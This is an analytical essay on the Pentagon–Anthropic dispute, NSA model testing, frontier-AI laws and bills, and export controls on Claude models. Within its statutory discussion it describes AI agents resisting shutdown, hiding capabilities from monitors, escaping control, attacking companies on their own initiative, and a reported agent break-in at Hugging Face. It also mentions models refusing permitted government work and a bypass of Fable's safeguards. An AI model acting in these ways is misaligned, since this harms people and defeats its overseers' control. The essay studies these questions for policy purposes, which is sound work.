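The threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. A government may badly need a product and still distrust its maker, and the distrust is more serious if the government depends heavily on the product. Michael's "very close" email is harder to reconcile with good faith, because a few more lines of contract language would hardly have made a saboteur safe to buy from.

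In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny also reports that they answered the point about access by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

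That is true of every AI developer, though, including OpenAI and Google, which also train each new model before the Pentagon receives it. Lin had found that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, so a hidden change would have to get past those tests. Katsas also mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation, according to Reuters. The nearest precedent was in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

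On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. That distinction is hard to accept in full because Michael's memo lists both the company's terms and its behaviour in the press as reasons the risk had grown.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

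On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

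A win would come too late to keep Anthropic in the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The case for the government

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or change the law that governs it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argued in a statement from the institute that a company can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

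Even a narrow restriction could cause trouble in a war. Suppose enemy jamming cuts off a swarm of drones from its operators, and a commander wants a model to help the drones continue the attack. Anthropic and the Pentagon might disagree about whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare". The commander can't wait for a court to interpret the contract, and if the answer depends on a call to Anthropic, the company has some control over the battle. Such control is less likely because Anthropic can't enforce its limits by technical means, but a contractor afraid of breaching its licence might still hold back.

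Other companies, including Palantir, had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so the Pentagon needed to do more than end its own contract to remove it. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable when the alternative was to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

This argument justifies replacing Claude in military systems, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's first order did, or banning Claude from civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute.

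### The case for the company

A supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that purpose. Hegseth's authority to order an officer to use a weapon doesn't make the weapon reliable, and Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon did about how Claude was trained and where it went wrong. Anthropic also wasn't trying to keep the military from finding another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch if it wanted to.

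The refusal was narrow, and Anthropic's terms apparently allowed Claude to suggest targets. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", after Hegseth had announced the ban. A model that only suggests targets would not be an autonomous weapon under Senator Gillibrand's proposed bill.

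A surveillance example with invented numbers shows why legality may not be enough. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and an analyst needs two days to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling a million Americans would take two million working days, or 8,000 analysts working 250 days each for a year. Congress might never have prohibited this because no agency could afford it. A model that did an analyst's two days of work in minutes would remove that practical limit, even though the law hadn't changed.

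In the long term, it would be better for Congress to change the law, since a contract binds only one company and the Pentagon can go to another. But legislation is slow, which gives a company a reason to refuse in the meantime, and its refusal doesn't stop Congress from later allowing the practice openly.

Anthropic's case is weakest where it wants to be both embedded in the military's work and independent of it. It sold a model for offensive hacking and intelligence analysis, so it was willing to help the military fight and objected only to two particular uses. A pacifist engineer's refusal to work on weapons is easier to respect. Anthropic's objection may still be right, but it looks more like a dispute between a customer and a supplier, which ordinarily ends when one of them ends the deal.

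### Critics of both sides and the rivals' contracts

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that companies were making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She was worried about models with few safeguards, but also about companies deciding how tightly a model restrains the military. On her view, a developer is making a decision that belongs to the state whether it loosens its safeguards or keeps them.

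Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at Cambridge, doubts that the companies' red lines mean much, because all four signed contracts in 2025 that mentioned autonomous systems. She is right to warn against trusting company statements too readily, but "autonomous systems" could include a supply drone or a program that patches software, so the phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic had agreed to the uses it later refused. A bigger weakness of the red lines is that a developer may not know whether the military is respecting them. When asked whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he didn't know.

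OpenAI says its contract also sets three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these closely resemble what Anthropic had asked for. The Intercept argues that the contract's wording still permits any use the government considers legal. Both accounts could be accurate if the limits ban only what the law already bans. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case because much of the released text is blacked out, including a whole section on "System Oversight".

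The documents also include a version of the OpenAI contract that described special "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and the department now says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. Even if the denials are right, the draft shows what the Pentagon asked for. A model that refuses less is not necessarily dangerous, since the commercial version might decline to discuss airstrikes with a soldier whose job is to plan them. But it leaves the government to decide whether to go ahead with requests that the safeguards would have blocked.

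Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified work. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had signed with seven firms, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). The others were Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to any one company's refusal, which gives each company less leverage when it wants to refuse.

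### The NSA as tester and attacker

Government testing of models is a different case because developers give access voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are covered. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme.

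"All" goes well beyond the order's covered models. The broader wording has an innocent reason, since only testing can show whether a model's hacking ability passes a threshold, and a model that falls short today may pass after an update. But a voluntary programme can't guarantee access to every model.

On the defensive reading, the NSA is an obvious choice because it helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and its hackers are good at judging whether a model could break into systems. Michael said examining models early could reveal weaknesses in electricity grids and public hospitals before attackers found them. According to Stassis, he gave OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" credit for agreeing to it.

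The other reading starts from the agency's second job, breaking into foreign networks. An agency that examines a model for 30 days before other trusted partners see it may learn about new methods of attack and about flaws the model finds in software that other countries use. It could report the flaws to the software makers or keep them for its own operations. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos in April 2026, which suggests that the agency uses frontier models as well as testing them.

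Keeping flaws secret has harmed hospitals before. The NSA had an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to lock computers across Britain's health service.

A 2017 White House charter sets out how officials decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. It makes the NSA the secretariat for those decisions and allows exceptions when an agreement with a private partner restricts disclosure. An agreement to test an unreleased model could fall under this exception. Executive Order 14409's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't restrict what the NSA may do with its findings, because it only limits what officials may require of developers. The unpublished testing framework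 might limit how the NSA uses them.

Both readings can be correct, because the same test serves defence and attack. The most important figures are how many of the flaws the agency passes on and how quickly, and it could publish them without describing any of the flaws. Frontier models also strengthen the case for disclosure. Before them, a spy agency could hope that a well-hidden flaw would go unnoticed for years. But if a model finds one during a 30-day test, anyone with access to the model after its release may find it too, and criminals could soon use it against American hospitals.

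## How laws and bills draw the line

Recent laws and bills on frontier models mostly avoid the word "weaponisation". It doesn't appear in the definitions of California's SB 53, or in those of two bills that reached Congress in July 2026. Their drafters instead set a level of harm and listed the ways a model could cause it, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether Mythos is a weapon. Disputes are then over terms such as "incident", "oversight" and "lawful", and a small change to one of them can determine whether the law covers a billion-dollar attack.

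### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state block a model. That limit may have helped it pass, since according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state proposals for regulating frontier models failed, while more moderate ones became law.

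The legal site Counsel Stack reproduces the statute's definitions. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" with these parts:

- **The developer's conduct.** The risk must come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- **The harm.** That conduct must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
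- **One incident.** All the harm must arise from a single incident.
- **The route.** In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things. It can give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

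Deaths and serious injuries count toward one threshold, and property damage counts toward another. An incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 21 others would be large enough, because the casualties total 51. One that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would not, because it exceeds neither threshold.

The definition begins with the developer's conduct and mentions users only as people whose control a model might evade. "Storage" covers poorly protected weights, and "use" covers models that a company runs only internally. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

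The statute excludes some risks, including those from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a rival's chatbot. In the dispute over marginal risk, California has in effect chosen to compare a model with a world without foundation models, at least for information. The statute also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

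### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The remaining exclusion covers risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Most military uses would fall outside the definition even without this exclusion. For example, if a model recommends a target, an officer approves it and a gun crew fires, the model hasn't helped to make a CBRN weapon, acted unsupervised or escaped anyone's control.

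Because of this exclusion, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to treat the risk from a lawful activity as catastrophic, even if the activity fits the rest of the definition and however many people might die. For example, a national laboratory that used a frontier model to help design a nuclear warhead would be getting expert-level assistance in creating a nuclear weapon. A swarm of drones that chose and attacked targets by itself might be acting without meaningful oversight, as might an agent that a military cyber unit used against an enemy's power grid.

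The exclusion doesn't cover foreign armies, state police, unlawful federal operations or someone who steals the weights from a government computer. It is less certain whether the exclusion covers contractors, since an engineer working under an officer's orders may be carrying out a federal activity, but the contractor's own research may not count as one.

A harder case is an agent that escapes from its operators during a lawful Pentagon exercise and shuts down hospitals. The risk arguably comes from the exercise, but the escape itself isn't a government activity. Counting the escape as a catastrophic risk fits the definition better, which includes evading a user's control as one way such a risk can arise.

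The word "lawful" causes the same problem here as in the Pentagon's contracts. A developer has to assess risks before any court has ruled on a particular operation. The definition doesn't specify whose view counts if the developer's lawyers think a planned weapon would break the law and the Pentagon's lawyers disagree.

California had little choice but to include some exclusion of this kind, because the US Constitution gives states very limited power over federal operations. Congress does have the power to regulate the Pentagon.

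### The FRONTIER Act and cyber weapons

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from his state. It has the same casualty and damage figures, single-incident requirement, threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and three exclusions, including the one for lawful federal activity. Congress could still deal with military use in other legislation, as the Gillibrand and Schiff bills propose.

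The main change is in how the bill treats assistance. It covers help in developing or releasing "a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". The help doesn't have to be expert-level, but it must be "not publicly available".

The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". A program that wipes a company's computers is presumably one. Whether an exploit counts is less clear, since a hospital's security tester and an extortionist could write the same code. As Emil Michael uses the term, Mythos itself would be a cyber weapon, and a model that helped engineers train the next Mythos would be assisting in the development of one. Obernolte probably didn't mean that, but the text doesn't exclude it.

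The phrase "not publicly available" also creates a second baseline. Suppose an open-weight model can already give a gang the same help with destructive software. The developer can't rely on the exclusion for public information, because the bill, like SB 53, disregards what other foundation models provide. But it can argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available, so the assistance clause doesn't apply to its own model. If that argument succeeded, one good open-weight model could remove cyber assistance from every closed model from the definition. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the assistance clause would prevent this.

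The FRONTIER Act would give officials much more power than SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition removes most of the meaning of "imminent", because a risk can be present years before any harm occurs. A house with bad wiring, for example, has a present risk of fire even if it never burns down. A judge would probably interpret the term as requiring more urgency than that, but "a catastrophic risk that is likely to cause harm soon" would be a safer definition.

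The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were good enough. This rule would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies qualify. The assessors would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

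That standard would allow a lot of risk from a valuable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster:

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion in expected harm a year

The benefits are five times the expected harm, so the model passes, although over ten years it would have almost a 10% chance of contributing to such a disaster. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are hurt. Still, this test requires precautions of a certain quality, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring this than SB 53 does.

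Officials could raise the bill's computation threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend the bill to smaller models that better training methods had made as good at hacking as larger ones.

### A $1.2 billion cyberattack under both texts

In an invented case, a developer's tests show that criminals could use its model to destroy a large payments company's computer systems, causing $1.2 billion in property damage. The risk is foreseeable, and the model's contribution is material.

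In the first case, a gang directs the attack. Its leader picks the company, the model writes the destructive software, and the leader approves each step. Under SB 53 this isn't a catastrophic risk, even though the damage is over the limit, because the model doesn't help with a CBRN weapon, a human supervises the cyberattack, and the model does what its user wants. If the model was jailbroken, it was the gang that evaded the developer's control, although a lawyer might argue that the model did.

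Under the FRONTIER Act, the same attack qualifies if the software is a cyber weapon and the model's help wasn't publicly available. This is the most important practical difference between the two definitions. Criminals who hack with AI usually direct it themselves, so California's definition leaves out the kind of cyberattack that officials talk about most.

Both texts cover cyberattacks that an AI agent carries out without meaningful human oversight. This includes a case where a company asks an agent to recover a missing payment and the agent attacks the payments company on its own initiative. It also includes a case where a gang gives an agent a general instruction to make money and then ignores it. Under SB 53, a criminal can therefore take an attack out of the definition by supervising the agent closely.

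This is odd but has some logic. Prosecutors can charge people who direct a cyberattack, but an agent acting alone may leave nobody to charge, so there is more reason to regulate the developer. This argument is weaker when the attackers are a gang in another country, because prosecutors often can't reach them but regulators can reach the developer.

Finally, the agent attacks three companies in separate incidents, each costing $400 million. The total is still $1.2 billion, but no single incident exceeds $1 billion, so neither text covers the risk.

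| Attack | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| One incident, directed by a gang | Outside | Inside, if the software is a cyber weapon and the help isn't publicly available |
| One incident, by an unsupervised agent | Inside | Inside |
| Three incidents of $400 million each | Outside | Outside |

Neither text defines an incident. If the agent breaks into the three companies months apart by different methods, there are clearly three incidents, but if it releases one program that spreads to all three in an hour, there is probably only one. Three break-ins over a weekend through the same flaw could count as one incident or three.

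The rule leaves out harm spread across many smaller attacks, which AI may make much more common. If criminals extorted 1,000 hospitals for $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would approach the threshold. A legislator might reply that ordinary criminal law deals with extortion and that a statute on catastrophes should stay narrow. That is reasonable for a reporting law, as long as nobody takes a low catastrophic risk to mean that a model does little damage.

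The FRONTIER Act excludes "the loss of value of equity", while SB 53 has no such clause. If $300 million of the $1.2 billion were a fall in the payments company's market value, only $900 million would count under the FRONTIER Act, and even the attack by the unsupervised agent would fall below the threshold. Neither text specifies whether sales lost while a company's computers are down count as a loss of property, though these could be much of the cost of a real attack.

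### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other House bill, H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Its sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* used the same phrase to explain when the government could step in, though the phrase isn't in the bill.

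The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) depends instead on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- a model's sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct that a developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
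- loss of control, which includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the clause on unintended conduct requires harm, so a model that hid one ability from a monitor could trigger the secretary's powers without causing any.

The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. Officials would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the figures might change. The bill wouldn't cover a laboratory that spent billions on a model but sold nothing. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models.

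All three versions of the $1.2 billion attack could count as covered incidents. The developer didn't intend any of them, and even a $400 million incident is well above the limit. "Economic damages" is broader than damage to property, so lost sales would probably count. The attack that the gang directs is the most doubtful case, because the bill requires the model's own conduct to cause the damage. If the model only wrote the software and the gang ran it, a court might attribute the damage to the gang.

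The bill has no exclusion for the armed forces, which makes the phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" hard to apply to military use. Suppose the US Army runs a commercial model on its own system and uses it in a lawful strike that kills 12 enemy soldiers. The army, as operator, intended the deaths, but the developer, which prohibits such uses, did not. If it is enough that one of them didn't intend the result, the strike is a covered incident, and the secretary of homeland security could order the developer to shut the model down during a war. A secretary probably wouldn't do so, but the clause needs either the wording "developer and operator" or an exclusion like the one in SB 53.

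The bill also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu has cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to pass the bill, but the break-in began during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception applied. The government would answer that the test ended where its controlled environment did, and that Hugging Face's servers were never part of it. The government has the better argument, but a shutdown order shouldn't depend on this dispute. Lieu could avoid it by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

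The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend accounts that they or the secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, illegal activity or "a violation of law or the terms of service". Developers write their own terms of service, so their definitions of misuse would help determine what a government official could ask them to stop.

In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

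### Grading models by hazard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would replace a single threshold with a scale. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

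The proposal is based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to match precautions to the germs they handle. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check safeguards while models were still in development.

The $1 billion line in the California definition separates a model that might contribute to $900 million of damage from one that might contribute to $1.1 billion, although the two are almost equally dangerous. An advantage of a scale with several levels is that a small difference in danger would usually mean a small difference in safeguards, though there would still be a line between one level and the next.

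The comparison with nuclear material and germs is weaker than it looks. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and its danger doesn't change when another laboratory acquires some. To grade a model, the agencies would first have to decide whose use to consider, whether to count its safeguards and which baseline to use. They would also have to regrade it after every major update. A scale could still be useful, but these difficulties make six months look optimistic.

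The proposal would also require documented risk assessments and independent tests before AI is deployed on high-risk military and intelligence missions, as is required for new weapons. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil liability if they concealed risks or recklessly ignored warning signs. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would exclude lawful Pentagon operations from the risks they count.

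### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

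The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. It would cover a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not. But a developer can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

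A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. It names four risks for them to assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code has influenced companies outside Europe. METR (2025) based a template for developers' safety policies mainly on it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four risks as its categories.

Only harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the American definitions. A developer assessing this risk would have to consider whether its model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, so a much larger version of the Russian campaign in Latin America could be relevant. SB 53 would not cover such a campaign unless it led to mass casualties or enormous property damage in one of the ways the law lists.

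Cyber offence covers help to human attackers as well as attacks by agents, and no rule requires a single incident to exceed a fixed sum. All three versions of the $1.2 billion attack could therefore matter in Europe, including the one spread over three incidents. However, developers there face more uncertainty because they have to judge what is "significant", rather than check whether a figure such as $900 million is below $1 billion, as they can in California.

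The Act exempts AI systems that are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike California's exclusion, this exemption applies to any government and doesn't require the use to be lawful. But the word "exclusively" makes it narrow for frontier models. If a defence ministry builds a targeting system around a commercial model, that system is exempt, but the model's developer still has duties for the model if it also sells it to banks and hospitals.

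### China's three kinds of misuse

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 as guidance rather than law. Law professor Wen Yuheng told CCTV News (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses three terms for risks in applying AI that English speakers often call "misuse": *wuyong* (误用, mistaken use), *lanyong* (滥用, abuse or excessive use) and *eyong* (恶用, malicious use). An employee who hurts a patient by trusting a model's wrong answer has used the model mistakenly, so the Chinese terms cover a case that NIST's word "deliberately" excludes. An extortionist's use is malicious. Abuse probably falls between mistaken and malicious use, but the passage that introduces the terms doesn't define where it begins.

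The framework puts loss of human control in a separate category, among the wider effects of AI on society. It also lists attacks by agents as a threat to networks. According to the framework, an agent pursuing a legitimate task may overstep the rules and "spontaneously" form an intention to attack. The American definitions avoid this claim about an agent's mind because they depend only on whether a person supervised the attack. That test is easier to apply, since investigators can look for a supervisor but can't easily show that software intended anything.

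TC260 grades risks by how people use AI, how capable it is and how widely they use it, while the unsigned American proposal grades the model. Under TC260's approach, the same model could therefore pose a higher risk in a power station than in a translation app. The committee introduced this grading in the previous version of its framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

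The framework also covers the acts of foreign governments. It lists export controls that cut off supplies of chips, software and services as a risk to AI safety, although an American official would call the same controls a safeguard.

### Human control in Britain's proposed compact

One of the Chinese framework's principles is that AI should always remain under human control, almost the same words China used after the Shenzhen summit. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham similarly called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

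Human control is a good principle for preventing an agent from attacking on its own, but it does little to prevent misuse. In both the $1.2 billion attack that the gang directs and a general's unlawful strike, a human is in control throughout, and the problem is who that human is. The compact would therefore need a separate rule about the purposes for which people may use AI, or would have to rely on its promise of "beneficial use" to limit those purposes.

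*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British law. The first is that the law doesn't yet define the harms or the acceptable risks. Others include the lack of a statutory power to get access to models and of a power to stop them.

### What is in force

Of the texts discussed here, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force in early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* recommends that Congress build on what the three states' laws have in common. The FRONTIER Act would instead replace much of those laws, with a clause that stops states from imposing their own rules on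 catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names all three laws as targets of the clause.

| Text | Status | What triggers it | Whose act it covers | Is military use inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident by a listed route | The developer's | Yes, except lawful federal activity |
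| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The same figures, with help on cyber weapons as an added route | The developer's | Yes, except lawful federal activity |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Resistance to shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or unintended harm of at least 10 deaths or $100 million | The company that offers the model | Yes, as there is no exclusion |
| Hazard-level proposal | Proposal | The model's hazard level | The developer's and the defence contractor's | Yes, with its own tests |
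| EU AI Act | In force | Systemic risk, with a presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The developer's | No, if the system is exclusively military |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Listed risks, graded by use, capability and scale | Developers', service providers' and users' | Its principles don't mention armed forces |
| Manchester Compact | British aim for 2027 | Loss of human control | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

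## Export control: treating a model as a controlled item

In June 2026 the US government used export control, rather than any law written for AI, to take a frontier model off the market worldwide. Cremean (2026), writing in a Berkeley law journal, defines export control as federal restrictions on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Legislators who draft AI statutes mostly start from an amount of harm, whereas export officials start from an item and a recipient and can refuse a sale before anyone has done anything wrong.

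### Lists, users and letters

The United States keeps separate lists for arms and for dual-use goods. The State Department administers the arms list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which implement a 1976 statute and also cover technical data about weapons. In *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Dep't of State*, federal judge Failla called the regulations' licensing requirements strict. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An arms exporter generally needs a licence whatever the destination. Whether a dual-use export needs one depends on the item, the country, the customer and the use, so a company might be able to sell a machine tool without a licence to a Norwegian shipyard but not to a Russian arms factory.

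A product can move from one list to the other without changing. In the early 1990s officials classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann for spreading his email encryption program. By 1996 the Clinton administration had transferred most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, as Michael Aaron Cody recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Emil Michael called Mythos a "cyber weapon", but that didn't put it on the arms list, and Commerce acted against the model using its dual-use rules.

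Even if an item is on neither list, officials can also control it because of who wants it. Section 744.22 of the EAR covers anything subject to the regulations if it might be for a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

BIS applies some of these rules through private "is informed" letters, which it uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent them to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers and often before issuing broader public rules.

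Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled code to a French colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to France. If the colleague has a green card, it isn't an export, because lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the rule.

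### Where model weights stand

The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration abandoned would have put model weights on the dual-use list for the first time. It used the kind of computation threshold that Gupta and Reddie criticise. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, developers don't currently need a licence to export closed weights merely because the weights are on a list. They might still need one to send the weights to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, because the rules on end users apply whether or not an item is listed.

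### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

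Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, noted that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

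Lutnick relied on section 744.22, which covers military intelligence, and a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these provisions to require a worldwide licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

On 18 June, four members of the House, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same ability. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

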